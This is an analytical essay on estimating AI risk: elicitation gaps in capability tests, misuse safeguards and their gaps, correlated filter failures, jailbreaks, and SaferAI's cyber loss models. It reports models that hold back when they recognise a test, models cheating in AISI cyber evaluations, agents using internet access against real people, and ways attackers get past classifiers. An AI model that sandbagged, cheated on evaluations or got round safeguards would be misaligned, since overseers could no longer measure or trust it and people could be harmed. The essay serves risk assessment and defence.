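A developer that has tested a model in only one way can estimate how much better it might do by looking at earlier models. The developer collects pairs of scores, each consisting of an early score and a later one that the same model achieved with better elicitation. It then works out the shift from the first to the second in log-odds, which for a success rate p are

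ln(p / (1 − p))

A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 30% has log-odds of −0.85. Log-odds are useful here because any shift in them leads to a rate between 0% and 100%, whereas a gain of 20 percentage points is possible from 30% but not from 90%. UK AISI and CAISI compare models on a similar scale, where a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task.

The results from McFadyen and colleagues provide some real pairs. The gains and ratios they report imply roughly these averages for a model's first answer and for its best answer after retries:

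| Test | First answer | After retries | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 58% | 64% | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 55% | 65% | 0.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 35% | 50% | 0.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 53% | 68% | 0.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24% | 42% | 0.8 |

The shifts have a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The simplest fit is a bell curve with those two values, and the analyst adds it to the log-odds of the new model's score.

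In an invented case, a new model scores 30% and the developer's threshold is 50%. The developer's own pairs gave a mean shift of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The model is over the threshold if its shift is more than 0.85, which is 0.09 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that its true rate is over the threshold is therefore about 46%, even though its measured score is 20 points below. A 90% range for the true rate runs from about 29% to 69%.

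The developer could deal with this by acting at a lower measured score, which is the idea behind alert thresholds. To keep the chance that a model is over the line at 5%, the developer would have to act once the model scored about 16%.

With the shifts from the table, the chance of being over the line would be about 6%, or 11% after allowing for there being only five pairs. Those shifts are also averages over six models, which hides how much the models differ. If the mean stayed at 0.54 but the standard deviation were 0.5, the chance would be 27%. So for the same score of 30%, the method can give a chance anywhere from 6% to 46%, depending on which pairs the analyst thinks are relevant.

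Sampling error comes on top. If the 30% came from solving 6 of 20 tasks, the measured log-odds have a standard error of

√(1/6 + 1/14) ≈ 0.49

which is about as large as the spread in the elicitation gap. In the invented case this hardly changes the 46%, since the middle of the distribution is already almost on the line. It matters much more when the line is further away. With a line at 70%, the chance of being over it is just under 4% from the elicitation gap alone and 10% with both errors.

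### Whether past gaps predict future ones

The method assumes that the next model's gap will resemble those of earlier models, which there is good reason to doubt in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that extra budget used to make little difference, because models lost track of the task or failed to recover from mistakes. From November 2025, new models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. A developer that had fitted its distribution to earlier pairs would have expected almost no gap for these models, when the gap was in fact large. AISI has found that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the mean shift may keep growing.

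The pairs also need to come from similar tasks. In AISI's example of how a larger budget could take a model over a threshold, the success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, a shift of 2.1, which is more than twice the largest in the table. Both scores in a pair must also come from the same model. Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 to 6 out of 10 is not a usable pair, because the newer version had new abilities as well as any that better testing might have uncovered.

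Early scores on dangerous abilities are often zero, and a score of zero has no finite log-odds. A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to each result. The change from 0 of 10 at 25 million tokens to 3 of 10 at 100 million then becomes a shift of 2.3 in log-odds. Adding a tenth of each instead makes the shift 3.8. An analyst can't tell from the data which correction is better, so the method is weakest for a model that has failed every task. The analyst could instead use the average number of steps, which is rarely zero.

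The later score in each pair is only the best anyone has achieved so far, so the fitted distribution predicts how much the next round of effort will add. The full gap may be larger. A developer could at least check that prediction by fitting the distribution to older models and counting how often newer ones fall within its 90% range. AISI is working on ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones, which would reduce the need to rely on older models.

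Outsiders can rarely judge how hard a developer tried to elicit a model's capabilities. AISI says that some organisations now report their limits on tokens and time, but not consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The median company scored 18% overall and 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. A policy that combined the best practice of all 12 would still score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas assessed. These scores measure what companies commit to on paper, and a company might test its models thoroughly without promising to. But a reader who has only the policy has little reason to assume a small elicitation gap. AISI says that it tried no special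 elicitation in its own tests of open models and so probably underestimated them slightly.

### When the model behaves differently in a test

All these calculations assume that the model performs as well as it can. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Neither extra runs nor paired scores would reveal a model that holds back whenever it recognises a test, because it would hold back in all of them.

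An analyst can only add a separate probability for this, and it would have to be a guess. If there is a 5% chance that the model in the last example is holding back and is really over the line at 70%, the overall chance that it is over the line rises from 10% to more than 14%.

Models can also score too high by cheating. When AISI checked five models in its cyber evaluations, all of them tried to get around the rules, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. If every attempt detected in GPT-5.4's runs had worked, cheating would have added at most 14 points to its score, but the automated monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some. Asking the models could not replace monitoring,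 because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI also reads transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating scores, and according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, it knows of no successful cheating that has affected its published results.

Cheating is easier to correct than holding back, because it leaves traces that a reviewer can find in the transcript. When a model holds back, the transcript may show only what looks like an ordinary failure.

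### From the range to a real network

The Last Ones is easier than many real networks because nobody defends it, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a route to the end exists. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders.

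In other respects, an attacker has advantages that a test leaves out. RAND's researchers saw one model save time and money by building on another model's work, whereas a model works alone on The Last Ones. AISI used to give models internet access in some tests because real attackers have it. In August it reported that agents had used that access to act against real people, and it paused its riskiest evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI has since tightened its controls on that access. The tests are now safer, but they may understate what a model could do with an open connection.

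Attackers can also try several targets. If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts and is used against ten similar networks, it has a 97% chance of taking over at least one, assuming the outcomes are independent. A developer that sets its threshold at a 50% success rate is therefore testing for reliability, which an attacker needs less than an ordinary customer does.

An analyst could treat the difference between the range and reality as another shift in log-odds, possibly a negative one. But the analyst would have to guess its size, because evaluators can't attack unsuspecting companies to obtain the second score in each pair. AISI plans to track how AI performs in penetration tests, in which organisations let testers attack their systems, and these could eventually provide some pairs. Until then, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats The Last Ones as the best public proxy for the ability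 to carry out multi-step attacks, but not as a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. Estimating financial losses from that ability requires a further model of attackers and victims.

Zero Energy is somewhat closer to a real network. It has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route to the end, so the models had to find their own. But it has no security team either, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lower bound of 78% applies to the range with that error. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, so the expense would hardly stop an attacker. However, AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, and a member of the public would have to get past them.

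## Safeguards against misuse: estimating how well a mitigation works

A developer whose model has a dangerous ability must argue that its safeguards keep that ability from people who would misuse it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind distinguishes this kind of safety case from an inability argument. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues write such a case for an imaginary company and show how it could estimate the harm that the safeguards fail to prevent.

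### Measuring the effort to get past safeguards

The imaginary company sells access to an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The company has trained the assistant to refuse harmful requests, and it uses AI classifiers to screen each request and answer. It also checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report holes in its safeguards, and patches known holes every 24 hours.

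To test the safeguards, experts list requests that represent the help an attacker would need. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers from the guarded assistant. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time. The company combines the curves and extends the trend beyond the hours it tested.

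The company measures bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to test anything else. It tells them when it would have banned them, and adds the time a second team needed to get a new account. The company also patches after every three fulfilled requests, even if 24 hours haven't passed. Otherwise, a red-teamer who found a way past the safeguards could use it on the whole list of requests in one afternoon, whereas the experts in the example judge that a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day.

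Clymer and colleagues try to err on the side of overestimating the risk. Their red-teamers are paid for success, may start with the easiest requests and, unlike real attackers, can see their scores. The estimate still depends on who does the testing. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 report that AISI is much better at finding new ways past Anthropic's safeguards than the company's other sources. A company that relied on the weaker testers would overestimate how hard its safeguards are to beat, although few novices would match AISI.

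The estimate also depends on how answers are graded. In the red-teaming for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), participants looked for a single method that would work on eight harmful requests, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least 50% of the unguarded model's score. An answer at 49% therefore counted as a failure, though it might be enough for someone who already has some knowledge. Clymer and colleagues use a continuous scale, which preserves the differences between answers below the threshold.

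### From effort to expected harm

A company could know that each harmful answer costs an attacker half a day and still not know whether that is enough. Clymer and colleagues therefore add a model of the attackers, in which

expected harm per year = a × D × (average chance that an attempt succeeds)

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a success. The chance of success depends on how long an attacker keeps going, so experts estimate how many attackers would give up after a week, a month or a year. To find the uplift, the company calculates the harm with the guarded assistant and subtracts the harm it would expect if the assistant did not exist.

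In this model safeguards only cost attackers time. If an attacker makes Q requests a day to an unguarded assistant, r requests take r/Q days. Let E(r) be the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards, and p(t) the chance of success after t days. Then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An attacker who gets the same answers has the same chance of success but takes longer to succeed, and many attackers will give up before then.

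In an example with invented numbers, ten novices a year begin an attempt, and anyone who finishes the work has a 5% chance of success. The work takes 240 days without AI and 60 days with an unguarded assistant, at three requests a day. That makes 180 requests, so if the safeguards add half a day to each one, the work takes 150 days.

| Extra time per request | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Successes added per year |
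|---|---|---|---|
| None (no safeguards) | 60 | 40% | 0.19 |
| A quarter of a day | 105 | 18% | 0.08 |
| Half a day | 150 | 8% | 0.03 |
| One day | 240 | 2% | 0 |

Without AI, 2% of the novices persist for 240 days, which gives 10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.01 successes a year. The last column subtracts this figure. If each request takes a full day, the assistant no longer saves any time.

If the company's best estimate is half a day, it reports 0.03. But if a quarter of a day, half a day and a full day are equally likely, the mean is 0.037, and the true figure has a one-in-three chance of exceeding a limit of 0.05.

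The table also assumes that every request is equally hard to get past the safeguards. An attacker would need to spend time only once to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on any request. If finding it took ten days and a third of the novices would persist for the resulting 70 days, the safeguarded assistant would add about 0.16 successes a year, nearly as many as with no safeguards. The red team's average time per request is therefore a poor guide if it never found such a method but an attacker might.

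Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can make them all conservative. The hardest assumption to defend is that AI affects risk only by saving time. Mowshowitz argues that an attacker may be stuck on one or a few problems, so a single conversation could make a large difference. In that case, safeguards that add half a day to each request would hardly reduce the risk. Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. Their case also covers only novices, so the developer must argue separately that its assistant adds little to the risk from skilled groups.

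### Updating the estimate after release

Far more people look for weaknesses in a safeguard after release than before it. Suppose red-teamers spend 2,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. They can then be 95% confident only that the rate of discovery is below about three per 2,000 hours. If users spend 100,000 hours a year looking, they could find as many as about 150 a year without exceeding that bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) covers rare events like these and distinguishes gaps in the evidence that more testing would close from those it would not.

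The imaginary company therefore keeps its red team working after release. The team searches the internet and black markets for new methods, as an attacker would, and the company recalculates the risk from the results. If the company forecasts that the risk will exceed the limit, it has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. Attempts begin at random times, and an attacker who is partway through keeps that progress and continues at the pace possible without safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the limit because attempts take a long time. A month would be far too slow if a novice could do the damage in a few days.

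Even when a month is enough to keep the total below the limit, it will be too late to stop some attackers. In the invented example, a novice on day 75 of 150 has done half the work and, with the safeguards gone, can finish the other half in 30 days. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, which seems optimistic if the news spreads.

This is a Monte Carlo simulation, but it randomises only the starting times. The number of attempts, the damage and the success curves stay fixed, so the result does not reflect the company's uncertainty about them. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with "highly uncertain parameters" and suggest using conservative values, though they warn that too much caution could make the company "cry wolf". Giving the inputs ranges, as in the earlier cyberattack example, would let the company see how cautious its result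 is.

### Coverage, time in force and success rate

One claim in the safety case is that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence is the company's own procedures and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. Neither rules out an accident inside the company.

A classifier can stop a harmful request only if the request passes through it while it is running. So a fuller estimate has three factors:

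share stopped = coverage × time in force × success rate when in force

Coverage is the share of harmful requests that take a route where the developer has installed the filter. If coverage is 97% and the filter stops 99% of the harmful requests it checks, it stops 0.97 × 0.99, or about 96%, of all harmful requests, so about 4% get through rather than 1%. If the filter is also down 1% of the time, about 5% get through.

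A developer that sees only the 99% success rate might spend its money on the wrong improvement. If the filter is always running, raising that rate to 99.9% would still let through 3.1%, because the filter doesn't cover all traffic. Extending it to 99.9% of traffic instead would reduce that to 1.1%.

The calculation treats harmful requests as evenly spread over all traffic, but attackers look for gaps. If half of all harmful requests came through the unfiltered 3%, just over half of all harmful requests would succeed, even though the filter's measured success rate would still be 99%.

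### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

Anthropic discovered a gap of this kind in its own biological safeguards. According to The Next Web, the company first released models with blocking classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they covered none of the traffic from its human feedback platforms. On these platforms, outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web and Mowshowitz both report that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

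Vendors vetted the contractors, and not all of the checks were strict. Anthropic says many vendors could not have screened out even the less demanding of the two classes of attacker it plans for, and that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

After Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

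That conclusion is plausible, but the review was least thorough where an attacker might have hidden. Someone hired as a red-teamer would have had a good excuse for asking harmful questions, and staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. Finding nothing concerning in 30 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 35 concerning transcripts among the 378. The review's reliability also depends on how many harmful conversations Claude Sonnet 5 missed, which has to be estimated separately.

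On the same platforms, a few contractors also exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biology. Mowshowitz says that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had avoided them rather than defeated them.

Anthropic's February report did not consider the feedback platforms, so even a perfect distribution for the classifiers' success rate would have left out this risk. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that other gaps exist. A developer could account for that possibility by giving coverage a range too, based on how many gaps it has found and how long they lasted.

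### Layers that fail together

Developers often use several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards each stop 95% of harmful requests and fail independently, 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of those requests get past both. If they fail on exactly the same requests, the second safeguard adds nothing and 5% get through, 20 times as many.

Most real pairs are somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures, the share that both miss is

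0.25% + ρ × 4.75%

A correlation of only 0.05 between the two layers' failures nearly doubles the share of harmful requests that get past both, to 0.49%, and a correlation of 0.2 raises it to 1.2%. Small correlations are hard to detect. In a test with 1,000 harmful requests, a developer would expect two or three to get past both layers if the failures were independent, and about five at a correlation of 0.05. Chance could easily account for that difference. The developer should still run both layers on the same requests and count the joint failures, because separate tests cannot show whether the layers tend to fail together.

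In October 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of safeguards: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks. It intended each layer to catch what the earlier ones had missed, and planned to update the real-time classifiers using data from the other layers. These updates should help against attacks that at least one layer has detected, but an attack that no layer detects never enters the data.

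The contractor gap was a more direct common-cause failure. The Next Web reports that a flag intended only for internal use switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic's later layers could not review harmful conversations that the first layer missed, because they were never logged as suspicious.

### Measured success rates

Researchers have published some measured rates for safeguards, but few for the systems that leading developers use. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that a system for screening genetic designs made with AI agents caught 72% of hazardous designs and wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless ones. The 1.1% comes from four false alarms among about 362 harmless designs, so its 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 2.8%.

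A false-positive rate of 1.1% produces many false alarms when hazardous designs are rare. If one design in 10,000 is hazardous, then among a million designs the system catches 72 of the 100 hazardous ones and flags about 11,000 harmless ones. A developer could reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, which lowers the success rate, or by exempting trusted users, which lowers coverage.

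The method for calculating a confidence interval matters when a safeguard makes no errors in a test. A common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much the estimate varies. If a filter stops 20 attacks out of 20, every new sample is also perfect, and the interval is 100% to 100%. *BioFirewall* therefore uses an exact method for its subgroups, which gives a lower limit of 83% for 20 out of 20.

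Two filters from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and PromptGuard 2, did much worse in *AgentRedBench* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents that work with business software. Each detected 0 of 133 attacks, with an interval of 0% to 2.3% for the detection rate. Neither raised a false alarm on 110 harmless cases, but a filter that never flags anything would get the same result.

A narrow confidence interval applies only to the kind of attack tested. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which used small, older models, one filter blocked all 100 prompts in one class of attack and none of the 100 in another. The researchers could be 95% confident that the first block rate was above 97% and the second below 3%. The average of 50% describes neither class, and an attacker who knows this will use the second. This difference is also a reason for developers to be careful when comparing success rates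 from different tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites work by Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that the conditions for comparing such rates across systems rarely hold.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker blocked by a filter can try again. If a filter stopped 99% of requests and each try were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The chance may be much lower if the attacker repeats an identical request, and higher if they learn from each refusal.

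*AgentRedBench* separated the effect of persistence from that of adaptation by comparing an attacker that repeated its first attack up to three times with one that could change its attack between tries. The adaptive attacker did better, but its lead shrank to about four percentage points in a variant with stronger fixed attacks. A developer that tests only with a fixed list of attacks will therefore overestimate how well its safeguards work, by an amount that depends on how strong those attacks are.

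Attackers can also use AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, argues that AI lets cyberattackers work faster and more broadly with fewer resources. If it also helps them find weaknesses in safeguards, a success rate measured last year is weak evidence about this year's attackers. Some rates can also become outdated when the developer changes its model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found that the performance of a safeguard that reads a model's internal activity depends on both the model and the attack, so developers have to measure it again for each new model.

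A developer can include attackers' adaptation in its estimate by asking how often they find a new hole in the filter and how long each hole stays open. Suppose the filter normally stops 99% of harmful requests, but every 90 days attackers find a hole that defeats it completely. If the developer closes each hole after two days, about 3% of harmful requests get through on average. If it takes 30 days, about 34% do. That time includes the period before the developer notices the hole, which can be most of it. When Anthropic learned that contractors had gained access to Mythos Preview, it contained the problem within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks.

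## SaferAI's cyber models: from benchmark scores to a distribution of losses

To get from a model's hacking ability to the damage it might cause, a developer also needs estimates about attackers and victims. SaferAI tried to supply these in two papers in December 2025. The first sets out a general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each one they calculated

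expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team estimated these factors first assuming AI gives attackers no real help, and then assuming increasingly capable AI. Dividing the second result by the first gives the uplift.

### Nine scenarios and a world without AI

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. Murray and colleagues started with 560 possible combinations. They dropped unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence companies, along with near-duplicates and attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference. The nine remaining scenarios cover five levels of attacker defined by RAND.

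| Level of attacker | Attack |
|---|---|
| 1: amateur | Redirects a company's invoice payments by phishing |
| 2: one to three criminals | Buys passwords, steals data and demands money |
| 2: one to three criminals | Phishes for logins and sells them |
| 3: gang of about ten professionals | Floods a company with traffic to knock it offline |
| 3: gang of about ten professionals | Ransomware against a small company |
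| 3: gang of about ten professionals | Ransomware against a large company |
| 4: leading state-backed unit | Cuts power from a regional electricity company |
| 4: leading state-backed unit | Cuts power from a major electricity company |
| 5: top unit of a leading state | Steals missile and aircraft designs |

The team published its full baseline for ransomware against small companies, in which a gang encrypts the victim's files, steals a copy and hopes for about $100,000. It assumed that some 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations. It then multiplied that number by the shares that are ten-person gangs, attack companies of this size, both encrypt and steal data, and break in through a software flaw, which left about 10 gangs. The team got a low end of 1 by choosing low values for most of these shares at once, and a high end of 40 by choosing high values.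 Combining low or high values like this can make a range too wide, though it may also offset people's habit of giving ranges that are too narrow.

The team estimated that ten people could make about 150 attempts a year, but got 350 from records of past attacks. It settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The records were hard to use because sources count different things. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 for every person involved. The team suspects that such figures include every phishing email or automated scan.

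The chance of success is itself a product. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what hackers do, lists 14 tactics, such as breaking in or moving to other machines. The team treats each relevant tactic as a step that has to succeed, and estimates its probability given that the previous step succeeded:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

In the ransomware baseline, the most likely success probabilities for the hardest technical steps are 60% for breaking in, 50% for running the gang's own code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 65% for reaching other machines and 80% for encrypting the data. Their product is 11%. Each of the other technical steps has a probability of at least 85%, and about 30% of victims then pay the ransom.

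### Linking benchmark tasks to attacks

Nobody has data on how these numbers change when criminals use AI of a given ability, so the team used two public benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. *BountyBench* (2025) tests whether an AI agent can detect, exploit or patch real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team used the Detect scores because detection is the hardest of the three tasks and the most relevant to its scenarios.

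SaferAI then ordered each benchmark's tasks from easiest to hardest. For Cybench, it used the time the fastest human team took to solve each task. BountyBench has no such measure, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in four different ways, combined the four rankings, and had an expert check part of the result. It then picked ten tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark and gave five of them to human experts.

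For each task, the expert imagines an AI that solves this task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten but usually fails at anything harder. The expert then estimates a factor such as a gang's chance of gaining administrator rights if it had full use of that AI. The estimates for successive tasks form a curve that links benchmark scores to that factor. An analyst can later place a new model on the curve without asking the experts again.

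The link is weakest for steps that have little to do with the benchmark. Each factor depends on only one benchmark, and neither of the two benchmarks tests phishing or negotiation. The human experts disagreed a lot about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also help a gang get its victims to pay. Some pointed out that in older models all abilities tended to improve together, so a good coder was also a good negotiator, whereas newer training methods can produce an AI that is excellent at code but not much better at writing. Others thought that company policy and professional negotiators decide whether a victim pays, however persuasive the gang is.

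The experts also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could include the probability that an attacker gets that access as a multiplying factor. A developer could enter its estimate of how often its safeguards fail there.

### Nine experts and fifty questions

Nuclear regulators had already used panels of experts to estimate quantities that nobody could measure. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They considered only ransomware attacks on small companies, a scenario with ten factors that AI might change. Each factor had five tasks, so every expert had to answer 50 questions twice.

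For each question, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lay within that range. Letting people choose their own range and then say how sure they are tends to reduce overconfidence. The experts worked alone in the first round, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters. In the second round they could revise their answers, but they didn't have to agree.

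The discussion gave reasons that a table of numbers would not have shown. Some experts expected AI to bring in more gangs because it lowers the skill required. Others replied that skill is not the main barrier, since the criminal group LockBit asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to pay a gang with a reputation. AI could increase the number of attempts by doing much of the slow technical work, but a gang that attacks more often attracts more attention from the police.

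The quality of the experts' answers varied. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should give wider ranges, and the team measured how closely each expert followed this pattern. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some of the outliers were apparently quite confident. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value, perhaps without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

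A simpler method is to ask experts for the total directly, as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* did with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. SaferAI's method lets a critic identify which step to dispute, which a single figure like 1.5% does not. But Murray and colleagues concede that splitting a question into parts can make the total less accurate by leaving out routes an expert would have considered when judging the whole. Experts can also agree on every step and still reject the formula that combines them.

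### From ranges to distributions

An expert who is 80% sure that a probability lies between 20% and 60% has given enough information to fit a curve. The team looks for one that peaks at the expert's best guess and has 80% of its area between those two values. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1 and can lean in either direction. For quantities such as the number of gangs it uses a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a lowest value a and a highest value b. If m is the most likely value, the mean is

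(a + 4m + b) / 6

With limits of 0 and 50 and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 15. The team treats the best guess as the most likely value because studies have found that people tend to report this value when asked for one number.

In each Monte Carlo round, the program picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. Suppose one expert thinks that AI triples each of the four factors and another thinks it changes nothing. If all four come from the same expert, the loss is either 81 times the baseline or unchanged, and the average is 41 times the baseline. If the program picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be only 16 times the baseline, and the 81-fold increase would occur in one round in 16 instead of one in two. Most rounds would also combine the two opinions into one that neither expert holds.

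This preserves the correlation that comes from disagreement between experts. The draws within one expert's distributions are still independent, so the simulation misses the case in which an expert has underestimated AI at every step. The model also doesn't connect the chance of success with the number of attackers, although more criminals would presumably attempt an attack that works more often. It holds defences fixed, which biases the estimate upward if companies use AI to protect themselves.

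The simulation produces a distribution for the *expected* loss. If a blackout that costs $1 billion happens once a century on average, the expected loss is $10 million a year, but no year has a loss of $10 million. A 5% chance that the expected loss exceeds $10 million is therefore different from a 5% chance of losing that much next year. Murray and colleagues hope to estimate the probability of actual losses, but the simulation as they ran it covers only expected losses. They would have to add a second layer of random draws for whether attacks happen and succeed, which they list as a possible extension. They would also need a separate model of extreme losses, because the experts gave ranges for the average damage and not for the worst case.

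### What the models found

With AI at the level of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They rose most for phishing by amateurs, because AI could already research recipients and write them personal emails. The team had left out attacks in which it expected AI to make little difference, so the count of seven is weaker evidence of a general increase than it seems. Expected losses rose further with an AI that could solve the hardest selected tasks in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase in every scenario, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

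The distributions almost always became wider as AI became more capable. Some of this is arithmetic, because tripling every possible loss also triples the differences between losses. The human estimates are better evidence that uncertainty grew, because the tails of their distributions became heavier with more capable AI even after the team rescaled the distributions to make their middle halves equally wide. The experts had some experience of what AI could do in 2025, but none of an AI that could solve every benchmark task.

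The human distributions were so lopsided that more than three-quarters of the rounds came out below the mean. One very high estimate on a panel of nine can easily produce this pattern. If eight experts expect a loss of $10 million and the ninth expects $1 billion, the mean is $120 million, and the ninth expert accounts for 93% of it. A reader who saw only the mean would not know that eight of the nine experts expected a far smaller loss.

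### Simulated experts

Answering fifty questions in two rounds takes an expert weeks or months, so the team used human experts for only one scenario. For the other eight, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the effect of AI. The team gave it five personas, including a malware analyst, a threat intelligence analyst and a specialist in network defence. In each persona, the model worked out which skills a benchmark task requires, gave a range and a best guess, and then criticised its own answer. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

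The team could compare human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the damage, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying two quantities that are each 70% too low gives a result about 11 times too low. The human experts' estimates of the added risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones.

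Murray and colleagues think the simulated totals may therefore be too low. That would affect most of their results, since the eight other scenarios have no human estimates to compare with. But the humans could also be wrong. In an earlier comparison, the simulated experts doubted that solving every task in Cybench would prove much, because the tasks are competition puzzles, and some human experts would agree.

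The simulated experts also varied less than the humans, as one would expect when one language model plays all five. They sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, which contradicts the exercise's rule that an AI that solves the harder task can also solve the easier one. A second round of estimates did not improve the results, although it usually does with human panels.

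*Scalable Delphi (2026)* argues that such simulations are cheap enough to use widely, fast enough to keep up with new threats, and easy for others to repeat. Repeatability is easily mistaken for accuracy. The paper's simulated experts gave similar answers whether they worked from Cybench or from BountyBench, with differences of at most 3.6 percentage points, but a language model that always underestimates the number of criminals could be just as consistent.

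### Two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce the risk

Expected losses fell in the espionage scenario and in ransomware against large companies when attackers got AI at the level of October 2025. The team gives two explanations.

The simulated experts wrote that AI tools of the time would cause friction, for instance by misleading skilled hackers, and they lowered several factors slightly. Small reductions compound, so if AI lowers each of the four factors by 10%, the expected loss falls by 34%. AI tools may cause some friction, but hackers can stop using a tool if they find it makes them worse, so a large and lasting reduction is hard to believe. The idea of friction may also have come partly from the team, which told the model in the prompt published with the method to allow for AI mistakes that take time to fix or that nobody notices.

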